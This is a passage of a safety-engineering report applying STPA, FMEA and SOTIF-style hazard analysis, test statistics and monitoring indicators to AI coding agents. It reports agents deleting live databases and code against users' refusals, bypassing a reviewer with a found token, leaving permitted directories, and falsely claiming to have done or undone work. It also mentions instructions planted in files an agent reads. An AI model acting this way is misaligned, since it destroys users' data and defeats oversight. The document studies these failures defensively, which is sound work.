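The operations team might fail to restore the missing records because its alarms respond only to outages. A database that has lost a table can still answer queries quickly, so no alarm goes off and the team believes nothing is wrong until a customer calls.

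A hazard can also arise when every controller makes a safe decision but the system carries one out wrongly or not at all. Suppose the agent correctly deletes 200 test accounts, but the database is configured to remove every record linked to a deleted account, including invoices shared with paying customers. Or suppose the reviewer blocks a command, and the agent then finds an access token in another file and sends the deletion directly to the cloud provider, where the block has no effect. The PocketOS agent also used a token it had found, although Crane's account does not describe a reviewer that blocked it first.

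To cover security, the analyst also asks whether an adversary could cause each scenario. For example, someone could write instructions into a file that the agent will read during a clean-up.

Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake at this step is to list single factors, such as "misleading table name", and leave out the scenario. This turns the method into a kind of FMEA. The misleading name did no harm for years. It became dangerous only when an agent that could delete tables read it, a reviewer also relied on it, and no alarm went off.

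### The resulting constraints

The analyst turns each unsafe control action into a constraint by negating it, and adds constraints that address the scenarios. The example yields the following, among others:

- The agent must not delete a table that holds records the company still needs.
- The agent must not delete an original until the database has confirmed that the copy is complete.
- The database must identify itself as live or test in its replies to the agent.
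- The reviewer must know how many records a deletion would remove, linked records included, and when those customers last paid.
- No deletion may reach the database or the storage volume without passing through the reviewer.
- The reviewer must not block an erasure that a customer has requested.
- The operations team must learn of every deletion from a customer table in time to restore the records before the last good backup expires.
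- The operations team must not overwrite newer records when it restores a backup, and must repeat any erasures made since the backup.

Only the first of these constraints was obvious at the start. Several concern information, and the company can meet them without a better model. Some must specify a number. For example, if the outside firm keeps each backup for 30 days and a restoration takes two days, the team has at most 28 days to notice the deletion. Each constraint can be traced through a scenario and an unsafe control action to a loss, so an engineer who later wants to remove a check can see why it is there.

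### STPA and FMEA on the same product

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to the same three scopes of the text-to-image product that they had analyzed with FMEA. For training data preparation, they began with six losses that artists and developers wanted to avoid, including loss of creativity, diversity and reputation. From these they derived three hazards: a training set that has low-quality text-image pairs, contains harmful content, or lacks diversity. Their control structure had two human controllers (a responsible-AI team that sets requirements and a product team that builds the filters) and the automated filtering.

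The analysts derived 22 unsafe control actions from four control actions. In one of them, the responsible-AI team delivers its filtering requirements too late for the product team to build the filters, which contributes to all three hazards. The FMEA listed a missing requirement as a cause of sensitive data getting through, but it missed this unsafe control action because its rows followed the six filtering steps, which did not include communication between the two teams.

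The analysis of product integration produced 16 unsafe control actions. One possible cause was a missing feedback loop, since the product team tunes the image model without seeing the results of the output filter, which the responsible-AI team designed. The product team could therefore set the wrong constraints on the model without noticing. The third scope, a filmmaker's use of the product, added nine more unsafe control actions, such as a client stating the requirements for a video later than expected.

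STPA produced 47 unsafe control actions, and FMEA had produced 47 failure modes. The equal totals are a coincidence and provide little evidence about which method is better, because a failure mode and an unsafe control action are different units and the analysts stopped before either list was exhaustive. The lead author also led both analyses, each of which took 10 to 12 hours per scope, so an idea from one could easily have entered the other. Both analyses found the language filter that removes new English words. The study supports the conclusion that the two methods overlap on technical faults, while STPA also finds problems in how people and teams work together.

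Leveson and Thomas make the much stronger claim that, in all the many evaluations comparing STPA with fault trees, FMECA (a close relative of FMEA) and other traditional methods, STPA found every scenario the others found and many more, at a much lower cost. In some of these evaluations, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. This is a good test, because the answer comes from a real accident and not from the team. However, Leveson and Thomas give no figures, and refer readers to presentations at workshops on their own method. People who attend such workshops are more likely to be good at STPA than at fault trees, and comparisons unfavourable to STPA are less likely to be presented there. The evidence would be more convincing if two equally trained teams had the same number of hours, and judges who did not know which team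 had used which method checked all the findings, including the false ones.

The company can use both methods. Rismani and colleagues suggest starting STPA before FMEA, because it is usually harder to change how the parts of a system interact than to change one part. The company could then use FMEA on the parts that its scenarios depend on most, such as the backup.

### Google's quota system

The best-documented use of STPA on ordinary software comes from Google. Google first used the method in 2020, according to slides from a 2025 conference of USENIX, an association for computing professionals. USENIX also published the article by Falzone and Treynor Sloss, which explains the method using a 2021 outage as an example.

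Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources. When a service consistently uses less than its quota, a program called the rightsizer reduces the quota. In STPA terms, this reduction is a control action, and it is unsafe when the new quota is below what the service needs. The analysts soon suspected that incorrect feedback could cause this. The figure for a service's current usage came from several data collectors and some complicated arithmetic. If the figure was too low, the rightsizer would work as designed and still leave the service with too few resources. Engineers had paid a lot of attention to the algorithm that adjusts the quotas and much less to the figures it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that this pattern is common in the systems they analyse.

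In 2021, the rightsizer received an incorrect usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service was using. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it did not notify anyone. When the delay ended, the reduction took effect and caused a significant outage.

Similarly, in the running example, holding every deletion for 48 hours protects the customers' records only if someone who can cancel the deletion learns of it in that time.

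The case is weaker evidence for STPA than it looks, because Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe it after the event, knowing which of the many possible scenarios came true. A team without that knowledge might have given the usage figures one line among hundreds. They write that Google has since used STPA to anticipate similar problems in many of its systems, and to find hundreds of scenarios with a few engineer-weeks of work per analysis. But they don't report how many of these scenarios would have led to an outage, or what another method would have found in the same time.

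Other Google accounts share this limitation. *Mapping a Better Future with STPA* (Klein, 2025) says that using the method during design prevented major incidents and saved months of rework. Nobody can observe an incident that didn't happen, so this claim rests on the engineers' judgement of what their design would have done. How widely they have used the method is better evidence that they find it worthwhile. *STPA for Software Workshop* (Klein, Barroso and Holthaus, 2026) reports that one of the presenters had applied STPA and a related method for investigating accidents to dozens of critical internal systems over five years. Google describes its work with the underlying theory as exploration.

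### Acting without probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is, so the company could end up with several hundred scenarios and no way to choose among them. Leveson and Thomas reply that such estimates would be worthless, because nobody can know the probabilities before the design is detailed, past data don't apply to a system that differs much from its predecessors, and people are bad at estimating the chances of rare events. They have seen projects dismiss hazards as extremely unlikely even though STPA later found plausible ways for them to occur. They also mention an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected its cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

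This is a good argument against invented numbers, but not against all numbers. Leveson and Thomas also say that software lacks the random behavior a probability would require. But a coding agent often behaves randomly, at least when the same request can produce different commands. Repeated trial runs can then give a usable estimate of the probability, as they can for an occurrence score in FMEA.

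Leveson and Thomas propose ranking the results by the losses they lead to. In the running example, this would put every route to destroyed data at the top, so it does not narrow the list much. VTT, a Finnish research centre, lists prioritising the results as an extension in its report on STPA. The company could also use STPA to find the scenarios and a fault tree to calculate the probabilities of the few for which it has measurements. It would then make easy fixes immediately, however unlikely the problem. For example, adding the word "live" to the database's replies takes less work than discussing how often the agent needs it.

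### The analyst and the cost

The result depends heavily on who does the analysis. Rismani and colleagues list the analysts' experience, biases and incentives among the limits of their study, and warn that a wrong map of the system will make the analysis wrong. The analysis is also hard to check afterwards, because it predicts events that may never happen.

Leveson and Thomas call their four types of unsafe control action provably complete. This is true in that a command must be absent, present, badly timed or of the wrong duration. But an analyst can consider all four types and still miss the context that makes a control action unsafe. The proof also covers only the commands on the diagram. Crane did not know that the token for web domains could delete storage volumes, so he would probably have left that command off the diagram, and none of the later steps would have added it.

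Mistaking a command for feedback is a less serious error. Leveson and Thomas point out that the analyst will usually find the same problem when she examines the feedback. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers beginners who get stuck on scenarios a formal structure, which reviewers can also use to look for gaps. But Thomas (2024) says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. In *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, Holthaus recalls being told as a young chip tester to put on his "evil" hat and throw the unexpected at the chip. STPA makes this more systematic, but it still relies on someone to think of unexpected events.

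The amount of work depends on the level of detail. The four controllers in the running example have ten control actions in total, which gives 40 cells. With two contexts per cell and five causes per context, the analyst would have to write 400 scenarios. She can write fewer by grouping commands at first and examining the details only where a hazard depends on them. Starting early also helps. Leveson and Thomas cite a 1984 claim that 70 to 90% of safety-related design decisions happen while the product is still a concept. The figure is old and comes from aircraft procurement, but a company will surely find it cheaper to give the reviewer more information before it has built the reviewer.

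### Controllers that nobody can read

AI raises a more basic difficulty because STPA requires the controller's algorithm and process model, and nobody can simply read these off a neural network. An engineer can look up when a brake computer applies the brakes, but not what the agent takes "trial_accounts" to mean.

Much of the analysis doesn't require this knowledge. Losses, hazards, unsafe control actions and constraints such as the one on linked records all describe the system from the outside. STPA has always included human controllers, who are opaque too. But an analyst can ask a pilot why he increased the power and expect his answer to resemble other pilots' reasoning. An agent will also give an explanation if asked, but that explanation need not describe what caused the command.

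She can test her hypothesis about the agent's belief. Suppose she copies the database, changes only the table's name, from "trial_accounts" to "customers_2025", and repeats the request a hundred times. If the agent deletes the table in 30 runs under the old name and in none under the new one, the name was very probably the cause. If it deletes the table equally often under both, she needs another explanation, perhaps that the agent believes the whole database is a test copy.

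Barrett and colleagues offer questions to help find such hypotheses. For each part of a control loop (controller, controlled process, actuators and sensors), they ask which characteristics of AI could cause a loss of control. Their framework covers a simple loop in operation. It does not yet fully address several agents working together or systems that modify themselves, and they leave open whether it could apply to AI far more capable than today's.

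In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested how much STPA has to change by applying it to three products that use very different kinds of AI. In the Netherlands, a linear regression model predicts sepsis in premature babies, and a clinician decides what to do. In Canada, a reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, is meant to adjust insulin doses for people with diabetes without a person in the loop. The third case was again an artist using a text-to-image model.

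The study found that the concepts and steps of STPA apply to all three systems but need adaptation for opaque models, autonomy and complex outputs. The degree of adaptation depends on the system. An analyst can read the weights of a linear model directly. An insulin controller that adapts to each patient may behave differently next month, so a process model written today would go out of date. An image generator that can draw anything has no finite list of outputs to check. The study produced a guideline, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), which lists what analysts should consider at each step.

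PHASE also takes account of disagreement about harm. Everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash, but artists, clients and developers may disagree about whether an image is harmful or provocative. The list of losses is therefore partly a political choice, and the company should record who made it. According to Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, the guideline helps analysts find hazards that build up from several minor issues, acknowledge social causes of harm, trace each harm to someone who can reduce it, and keep looking for new hazards. They base these claims largely on their own experience as the analysts. The case studies show that STPA can be used on AI products, but they do not measure what share of the eventual harms it would catch.

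### Language models as assistants

A language model could draft much of the table, as models did for failure modes in the study by Nair and colleagues. Going through ten control actions and four types is repetitive, and boredom will not cause a model to skip a cell. But the model may fill cells with plausible contexts that cannot occur in this system, which someone then has to read and reject.

The company can test whether the model's help is worth having. Its analysts first complete a table without the model, then remove 20 of the entries and ask the model to fill the gaps. Suppose it restores 15 of them and proposes 60 others, of which the analysts accept six. It has then recovered 75% of the known entries, and 10% of its other suggestions were useful. The benefit is the six entries the analysts had missed, and the drawback is the time they spent rejecting the other 54. A test on a published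 example would be less informative because the model may have seen the answers in training.

If the same model runs the agent and drafts the analysis, it may well mistake "trial_accounts" for test data in the analysis too, and leave the customers' table out of the column where it belongs. A person who knows what the company's tables contain should therefore fill in the contexts for deletion before looking at the model's suggestions.

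## What an analysis before release can miss

Even an analyst who knows every table can list only the contexts she thinks of, and she has to stop somewhere. Safety engineers limit the task by describing the product's purpose, its likely misuses and the conditions in which it has to work. This makes the analysis manageable, but hazards outside the description are easy to miss.

### Intended use, foreseeable misuse and operating conditions

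The intended use is what the supplier offers the product for. In the running example, it is routine database maintenance requested by the company's programmers. Operating conditions are the circumstances the design relies on, such as a working reviewer, a backup less than a day old and only one agent running. If two programmers start the agent at the same time, they are still using it as intended, but they violate the last of these conditions, and one agent may delete a table that the other is still copying.

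Reasonably foreseeable misuse covers the predictable ways people depart from the intended use. A programmer in a hurry might approve the agent's plan without reading it, or give the agent her own administrator password because its account lacks a permission. She means no harm, and an analyst could predict both mistakes after watching people work for a week.

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), better known as ISO 21448, gives similar examples from driving. A driver may stop paying attention while the car steers itself, or may think the automation is on when it is off. The standard does not cover cyberattacks or deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use.

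This line is harder to draw for an agent. Altering a car's steering takes tools and time, but a user can alter an agent's behaviour by typing a sentence. A programmer who writes "don't stop to ask me about deletions" is switching off a safeguard, but she is also using the product as the provider offers it. Anyone tired of confirmation messages might write this, so the analyst should treat it as foreseeable misuse.

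### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A companion series, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics and assumes that a car is safe if it works as intended. ISO 21448 does not, since a car without faults may still misperceive its surroundings, handle unusual sensor inputs badly or make an unexpected decision. ISO notes that such problems are particularly relevant to machine learning. A triggering condition is the specific circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour, such as the misleading table name "trial_accounts" in the coding agent's case.

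The standard divides scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the development team knows about them, as Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, a software vendor's guide, explains. For the coding agent, the division could look like this:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The agent deletes a table that holds only invented records | The agent cleans up test data while "trial_accounts" holds paying customers |
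| Unknown | A programmer writes her request in Portuguese, and the agent does what she asked | The disk fills up during a clean-up, and the agent makes room by deleting a backup that is waiting for upload |

The team could not have written the bottom row before release. It learns of such scenarios from a test, an outsider or an accident.

Once the team knows a scenario is unsafe, it can change the design or restrict the product so that the scenario can't occur. ISO 21448 has one clause on evaluating known scenarios and another on the risk that remains from unknown ones. The 2022 edition added a clause on the period after release, when manufacturers monitor vehicles in the field.

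Scenarios can also become less safe. For example, deleting a table of test records becomes dangerous once someone adds a real customer's record to it, even if the agent and the reviewer have not changed.

An analysis can list many known scenarios and still miss many unknown ones. Ten thousand variations on the same clean-up request may cover less of how people actually use the software than fifty requests drawn at random from the previous month.

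### Products without a list of uses

ISO 21448 applies even to fully automated cars, which also operate in open-ended conditions. But a carmaker knows that its product will be used for driving, and everyone agrees that a collision is bad. The provider of a general-purpose model doesn't know in advance what its product will be used for, and people agree less about what counts as harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Oxford, finds that methods engineers developed for bounded, deterministic systems are hard to apply to such models. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the product around it. Most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

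The same output can be safe for one user and unsafe for another. An answer about the maximum dose of a painkiller may help a nurse but endanger someone who is suicidal, and the provider has to judge the answer without knowing who will ask. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often assess a model early, while many harms emerge only after other firms have built it into their products.

Whether a hazard is known depends on whose knowledge counts. In the PocketOS case, Railway had documented that deletion through its interface was permanent, but Crane did not know that his token allowed deletion. A provider may have seen its agent search files for passwords, while only the deployer knows which files contain them, so neither could describe the whole scenario alone. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no standard way to list such dependencies or to settle who is responsible for them,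 so hazards can be missed where products connect.

Among the open problems, their review classes the neglect of foreseeable misuse as a shortcoming in implementation, meaning organisations could do much better with existing ideas if they made the effort. It classes unknown risks, unprecedented events and unclear system boundaries as challenges to established risk management itself.

Much of ISO 21448 is still useful if the analyst starts from actions. The company can't list every request its programmers will make, but it can list the commands the agent can give and the passwords and tokens it can reach. A rule against deleting customer tables then applies to every request, including those in Portuguese. One adaptation that Ziosi and colleagues describe also starts from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do. Starting from actions works less well for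 a chatbot that only produces text, because the harm depends on what the reader does with the text.

### The limit of a clean test

Testing can reveal unknown scenarios, but a test without failures proves surprisingly little. Suppose that each use of a product fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

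(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The 3,000 trial runs of the coding agent without a failure could support only the claim that its failure rate is below one in a thousand. If people use a product a million times a day, that result could still mean nearly 1,000 failures a day.

The true number may be much lower, but the test can't show this. A product that fails 100 times a day would pass the same test 74% of the time, so a pass hardly distinguishes it from a product that never fails. The company would need three million trials without a failure, equal to three days of the product's use, to lower the bound to one failure a day.

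Ziosi and colleagues cite a much stricter limit from American aviation, where failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. By the same formula, a manufacturer would have to fly three billion hours without such a failure to show that it met the limit. That would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, more than 800 years. So the evidence has to come largely from analysing the design, for example by showing that several independent parts would have to fail together. The weakness of testing is a reason to do hazard analysis as well as monitoring.

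The formula also assumes that the testers recognise every failure. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. The company can't apply the formula if it repairs the agent after each failure and repeats the same 3,000 requests until all of them succeed. It would have selected an agent that passes those requests, so it needs new ones to learn how the agent handles others.

### Why real use weakens the bound

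The bound applies only to uses that resemble the test. Suppose the agent handles ordinary requests perfectly but deletes the wrong table in 2% of requests with ambiguous table names. The testers mostly wrote clear requests, so only 30 of the 3,000 included such a name. The chance that all 30 succeed is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the agent could easily pass.

In real use, 20% of requests involve ambiguous names because programmers at many companies have named tables carelessly for years. The agent then fails in 0.4% of all uses, or 4,000 times a day, which is four times the upper bound the company calculated. The company applied a correct formula to the wrong population. Only 30 of its trials involved ambiguous names, so the formula gives an upper bound of about 10% (3/30) for those requests.

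Trials may also be less independent than they look. If the testers wrote 30 requests and had a program produce 100 versions of each, the results for versions of the same request will probably be similar. In the worst case, the 3,000 trials are equivalent to only 30, and the company's bound is again about 10%.

Ziosi and colleagues list further differences between evaluations and real use. Testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will, and small changes to a prompt's wording can change the results considerably. Most assessments also examine a model in isolation, although it may later work alongside other agents. If the provider replaces the model, the company has no clean trials of the new one.

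A gradual release avoids part of this problem because it samples real requests. If the company first gives the product to 1% of its users, it gets 10,000 uses a day. A day without failures lowers the bound to 300 failures a day at full scale, provided that the first users resemble the rest. Early users are often volunteers, who may be more careful than everyone else. And if the true rate is one in a thousand, these users will suffer about ten failures that day.

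### What went wrong with coding agents

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compared failures in real use with those that researchers had studied. They collected 16,586 public reports that users had filed on the official GitHub pages of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which reports concerned safety, leaving 789. People then read these and removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs without operational consequences, which left 547 confirmed safety failures.

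Safety here means avoiding unintended harm in ordinary use, excluding attacks. In one case, a developer told an agent to add new code without modifying existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, the system failed to start, and the agent falsely claimed to have undone the change. In another case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session.

Al Hasan and Biswas rated the severity of 547 failures on a five-point scale. They rated 176 as 4 (high), meaning severe but recoverable with a lot of manual work, and 150 as 5 (critical), meaning immediate and irreversible harm. These two groups make up 60% of the failures. Data loss occurred in 170 cases and a security breach in 101. More than 65% of the failures happened while agents were fixing bugs or setting up and configuring software.

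For the comparison, they started with 68,816 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 22 leading venues. Keyword searches, another vote by the three models and manual reading reduced these to 148, and following citations added 37, for a total of 185. They then sorted the failures in both collections into 33 types, including these:

| Type of failure | Issues (of 547) | Papers (of 185) |
|---|---|---|
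| Violating an explicit instruction or constraint | 221 | 2 |
| Destructive operation, such as deleting data without authorization | 134 | 0 |
| Authorization bypass, such as leaving the permitted directory | 100 | 0 |
| Claiming to have done something without evidence of doing it | 86 | 0 |
| Importing a software package that does not exist | 1 | 6 |
| Copyright violation | 1 | 10 |

An issue could belong to several types, so the counts can't be added together. Still, researchers had evidently focused on the code that models write, while many users complained about what agents did to their systems.

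False claims of success also affect testing. A company that counts failures by asking the agent whether it completed each task will miss many of the worst ones. Testers should compare the database before and after each run.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Users chose which failures to report. They are more likely to write about a lost month of work than a small annoyance, so severe failures are probably overrepresented. They also can't report what they don't notice. Copyright violation appears in only one issue, perhaps because few users would recognise code copied from another firm. The papers may be a better guide to that hazard than users' reports.

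Nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed successfully, so failure rates can't be calculated from the number of reported failures. Al Hasan and Biswas write that the risk of catastrophic failure rises with an agent's autonomy, but they acknowledge that their data show only where reported failures are concentrated. Bug fixing may account for the most reported failures partly because it is what people most often ask coding agents to do.

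The failures are concentrated in a few popular tools, and public reports probably underrepresent what happens inside companies. The language models discarded 95% of the issues before anyone read them, and since this filter favoured precision over completeness, there may have been many more failures than 547. The mix of failures also changes quickly. Cases of agents forgetting the state of a project peaked at 22 in September 2025 and fell to 5 in January 2026, possibly because newer models could handle longer sessions.

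The zeros in the last column need even more caution. The collection included only papers that the language models classified as primarily about generating code, so it could have left out research on agents that delete other kinds of files. For part of the period, coding tools mostly suggested code and couldn't delete anything. A researcher who studies invented packages also isn't predicting that agents will never erase a database. The relevant comparison would be with the hazard logs that the tools' makers wrote before release, which Al Hasan and Biswas did not have.

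### Would a better analysis have found these failures?

Analysis before release may be poor at predicting hazards, in which case most of them would have to be found through monitoring. The hospital teams that Shebl and colleagues studied provide some support for this, since they overlooked omitted doses even though they were analysing their own procedures. But an analysis of each particular product might have found most of the hazards that general research had not covered.

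An analysis before release could probably have found the risk of destructive operations and authorization bypasses. An analyst using STPA asks when each command would be unsafe to give, and for deletion she will think within minutes of data that is still needed. She could also have learned of the risk from an earlier incident, mentioned by Al Hasan and Biswas, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Fortune reported this in July 2025, nine months before PocketOS lost its volume.

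The exact route to a failure is much harder to predict. In one issue, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames. The agent mistook the filter's word list for offensive content and deleted the code, even though the developer had refused permission. Hardly any analyst would have predicted this, but a constraint on an action can protect against causes that nobody foresaw. If a separate program enforces the user's refusal, it blocks the deletion whatever the agent's reason.

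An analysis before release covers only losses that someone has named. A developer asked an agent to set up cloud services for a small dataset, and the agent chose a database costing $375 a month. The developer noticed six months later, when the bill had reached $2,400 instead of about $30. The agent was allowed to create databases, so a check on permissions would not have helped. An analyst who had listed wasted money as a loss could have set a spending limit. A monitoring team could have caught the mistake within days, but only if it too had thought to measure costs.

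The company can get a rough idea of what its list is missing by having two teams analyse the product separately. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards, the other finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 hazards are also 60% of all the hazards, the total is about 50. The two lists contain 46 different hazards, so about four are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because some hazards are harder to find than others and two teams from one company will miss some of the same ones. For example, if neither team knows what a token can do, comparing their lists won't reveal the hazards that result from it.

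After six months of use, the company can also check each failure against the list of hazards it had at release. This shows whether the analysis missed the hazard or whether nobody acted on a hazard that was listed, in which case a longer list would not have helped.

Monitoring can't replace the analysis where harm is immediate and irreversible, as it was in the 150 critical cases. By the time an alarm goes off, the data is gone, and the company can protect only later customers. Ziosi and colleagues also describe current monitoring of general-purpose models as largely voluntary and fragmented. The company should therefore concentrate its analysis on actions it can't undo and, where possible, make them reversible, as the 48-hour delay does for deletions.

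## Hazard logs, safety indicators and event logs

A year after release, the engineer who introduced the delay on deletions may have left the company, and her successor may see it only as a step that slows everyone down. The hazard log preserves the reason for the delay, safety indicators show whether it still protects the records, and the event log provides evidence when something goes wrong.

### An entry in the hazard log

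A hazard log has one entry for each hazard, and the company maintains it for as long as the product is in use. This is an entry for wrongful deletion in the running example, with invented test results:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Wrongful deletion: the system is deleting or overwriting records that the company still needs |
| Loss | Permanent destruction of customer data |
| Unsafe control actions | The agent deletes a table that holds paying customers' records. The reviewer does not block the command. The operations team restores a backup over newer records. |
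| Scenarios | The agent and the reviewer both mistake "trial_accounts" for test data. The agent finds a token in a file and sends a deletion straight to the cloud provider. |
| Constraints | The agent must not delete a table that holds needed records. No deletion may bypass the reviewer. |
| Controls and evidence | The reviewer missed 20 of 200 destructive commands that engineers wrote as a test. Planned: the database will refuse to delete any table containing a customer who paid in the past month. |
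| Assumptions | The reviewer catches the agent's own mistakes as often as it caught the engineers' commands. Apart from its own credential, the agent can reach none that deletes data. The provider has not changed the model since the trials. |
| Owner | Head of operations |
| Status | Open until the database rule is in place |
| Review | Every three months, and after any incident or change of model |

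The status of a hazard log entry describes the safeguards against the hazard. Engineers close a bug report once they have fixed the bug, but a hazard such as wrongful deletion remains possible as long as the agent can delete anything. An entry is "open" while any planned safeguard is missing and "controlled" once all of them are in place and tested. If the company accepts the remaining risk, the log should name the person who made that decision.

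The team should also keep old versions of each entry. After an incident, investigators will want to know what the team believed when it happened, and they can't find that out if someone has since overwritten the list of assumptions with a corrected one.

The owner of a hazard log entry needs enough authority and time to act, but shouldn't be the only person who checks it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU's code for providers of general-purpose models separates four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. A small company won't have four departments for this, but it can ask someone outside operations to check the head of operations' entries twice a year.

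### From the entry to its indicators

The company can now turn the constraints and assumptions into indicators it can count. Each indicator needs a threshold, an owner and an action to take when the count reaches the threshold.

| Measurement | Threshold | Owner | Action on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful deletions, from a nightly comparison of missing customer records with approved clean-ups and erasure requests | One | Head of operations | Restore the records and find the cause |
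| Wrongful deletions in a month | Four | Head of operations | Withdraw the agent's permission to delete |
| Deletions in the database's or cloud provider's log without an approval in the reviewer's log | One | Security engineer | Stop the agent and revoke the credential it used |
| Credentials within the agent's reach that can delete data, apart from its own | One | Security engineer | Remove the credential the same day |
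| Differences between the model in use and the model in the trials | One | Product manager | Restrict the agent to reading until the team repeats the trials |

The monthly threshold of four is based on the fault tree, which gives an estimate of about one executed destructive command a month if the agent and the reviewer make mistakes independently. If that estimate is right, and one destructive command doesn't make another more likely, the chance of four or more in a month is about 2%. If the agent and the reviewer share misunderstandings, the expected number is 5.5 and the chance of four or more is about 80%. A threshold of two would catch this problem more reliably, but it would cause an alarm in 26% of normal months, and people would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

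A lagging indicator counts events that have already happened, while a leading indicator gives warning before they do. The same measurement can be both. For example, the number of wrongful deletions is a lagging indicator of the hazard but a leading indicator of permanent loss of the records, because the team can still restore them. An agent's access to a credential it shouldn't be able to reach is a leading indicator of both the hazard and the loss.

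Lagging indicators are easier to trust because they record losses that have already happened, such as a missing record. But they are of little use for rare losses. The fault tree predicted a permanent loss of data about once in fifty months, so the company has a 79% chance of getting through its first year without one. If the true risk is 5.5 times as high, the chance is still 27%. A year without losses therefore hardly distinguishes a good system from a bad one, so the company has to watch for the conditions that would lead to a loss.

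### Indicators for assumptions

Leveson and Thomas derive leading indicators from the assumptions behind a hazard analysis. They use the term for a warning sign that an assumption is failing or weakening. An assumption may have been wrong from the start, or it may stop being true as the system and its surroundings change. General figures that many companies collect, such as the number of minor accidents, may have little to do with what makes a particular system dangerous.

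The analyst asks whether each assumption could plausibly fail, without estimating how likely that is. She then chooses shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which limit the harm if it fails. She also names signposts, which are foreseeable events that should prompt a new analysis. In the running example, giving the agent a credential with narrow permissions is a shaping action, and keeping backups with an outside firm is a hedging action. The provider's announcement of a new model is a signpost, while the indicators are for detecting unannounced changes.

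The PocketOS case shows why this is useful. Crane's assumption about what his token could delete was false from the day he created the token, so monitoring for a rise in errors would not have revealed the problem. Routinely checking what each token allowed might have, if Railway made that information available, but Crane would first have had to recognise that he was making an assumption.

### Safety cases that change with the data

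UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, connects safety performance indicators to a safety case. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a product is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Its claims rest on smaller claims or directly on evidence. A safety performance indicator checks whether one of these claims still holds by comparing a measurement with a threshold. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of requests an agent completes in a day, can fall by half without making any safety claim false.

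For example, the company might claim that no deletion bypasses the reviewer. A single deletion without approval refutes this, even if the agent removed only test data and no customer complained. The company must then correct the system or find a different argument that it is safe.

Other claims need more data, such as the company's claim before release that the reviewer misses 10% of destructive commands. After five months, the agent has drafted 50,000 commands. The team has checked them by hand and found 50 destructive ones, of which the reviewer had missed 14, or 28%. If the true rate were 10%, the team would expect five misses, and chance would almost never produce 14.

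When the company puts the new figure into the fault tree, the probability that a command is destructive and gets past the reviewer rises from 0.0001 to 0.00028. That means 2.8 wrongful deletions a month and a permanent loss about every 18 months instead of every 50. At that rate, deletions would reach the monthly threshold of four in fewer than a third of months, so the team also has to examine results accumulated across months.

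*Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes automating part of this process, using the kind of indicators UL 4600 recommends. Software can identify every claim that depends on the 10% figure, but a person still has to decide whether one loss every 18 months is acceptable.

The easiest response to a breach is to raise the threshold. This may be justified, for instance if the agent now handles twice as many requests. But an indicator's owner shouldn't be able to change its threshold alone, and the hazard log should keep the old value and the reason for the change.

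### What teams monitor now

A NIST report from March 2026, published as NIST AI 800-4, describes current practice. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by topic, which resulted in six categories of monitoring. The examples in the last column apply them to the coding agent:

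| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of clean-ups that remove only test records |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Hours in which the reviewer was down |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Share of plans that users approve within two seconds |
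| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Credentials within the agent's reach |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and other rules? | Erasure requests past their deadline |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Data losses at all the companies that use the agent |

Only the provider could measure the last of these, and only if its customers reported their losses.

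Operational and compliance monitoring received less attention than the other categories in both the workshops and the papers. Workshop participants talked relatively more about human factors, and the papers covered security more. These figures cover only what people discussed, which may differ from what they monitor. For decades, companies have measured whether their servers are running, so there may be little new to say about it.

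One participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Others didn't know what to measure, or asked whether anyone had established a baseline. Rao and colleagues don't report how many teams have this problem. It can easily arise, because a company can buy a monitoring tool without deciding who may switch off a product that earns money. To fill in the last column of the indicator table, the company must decide this in advance.

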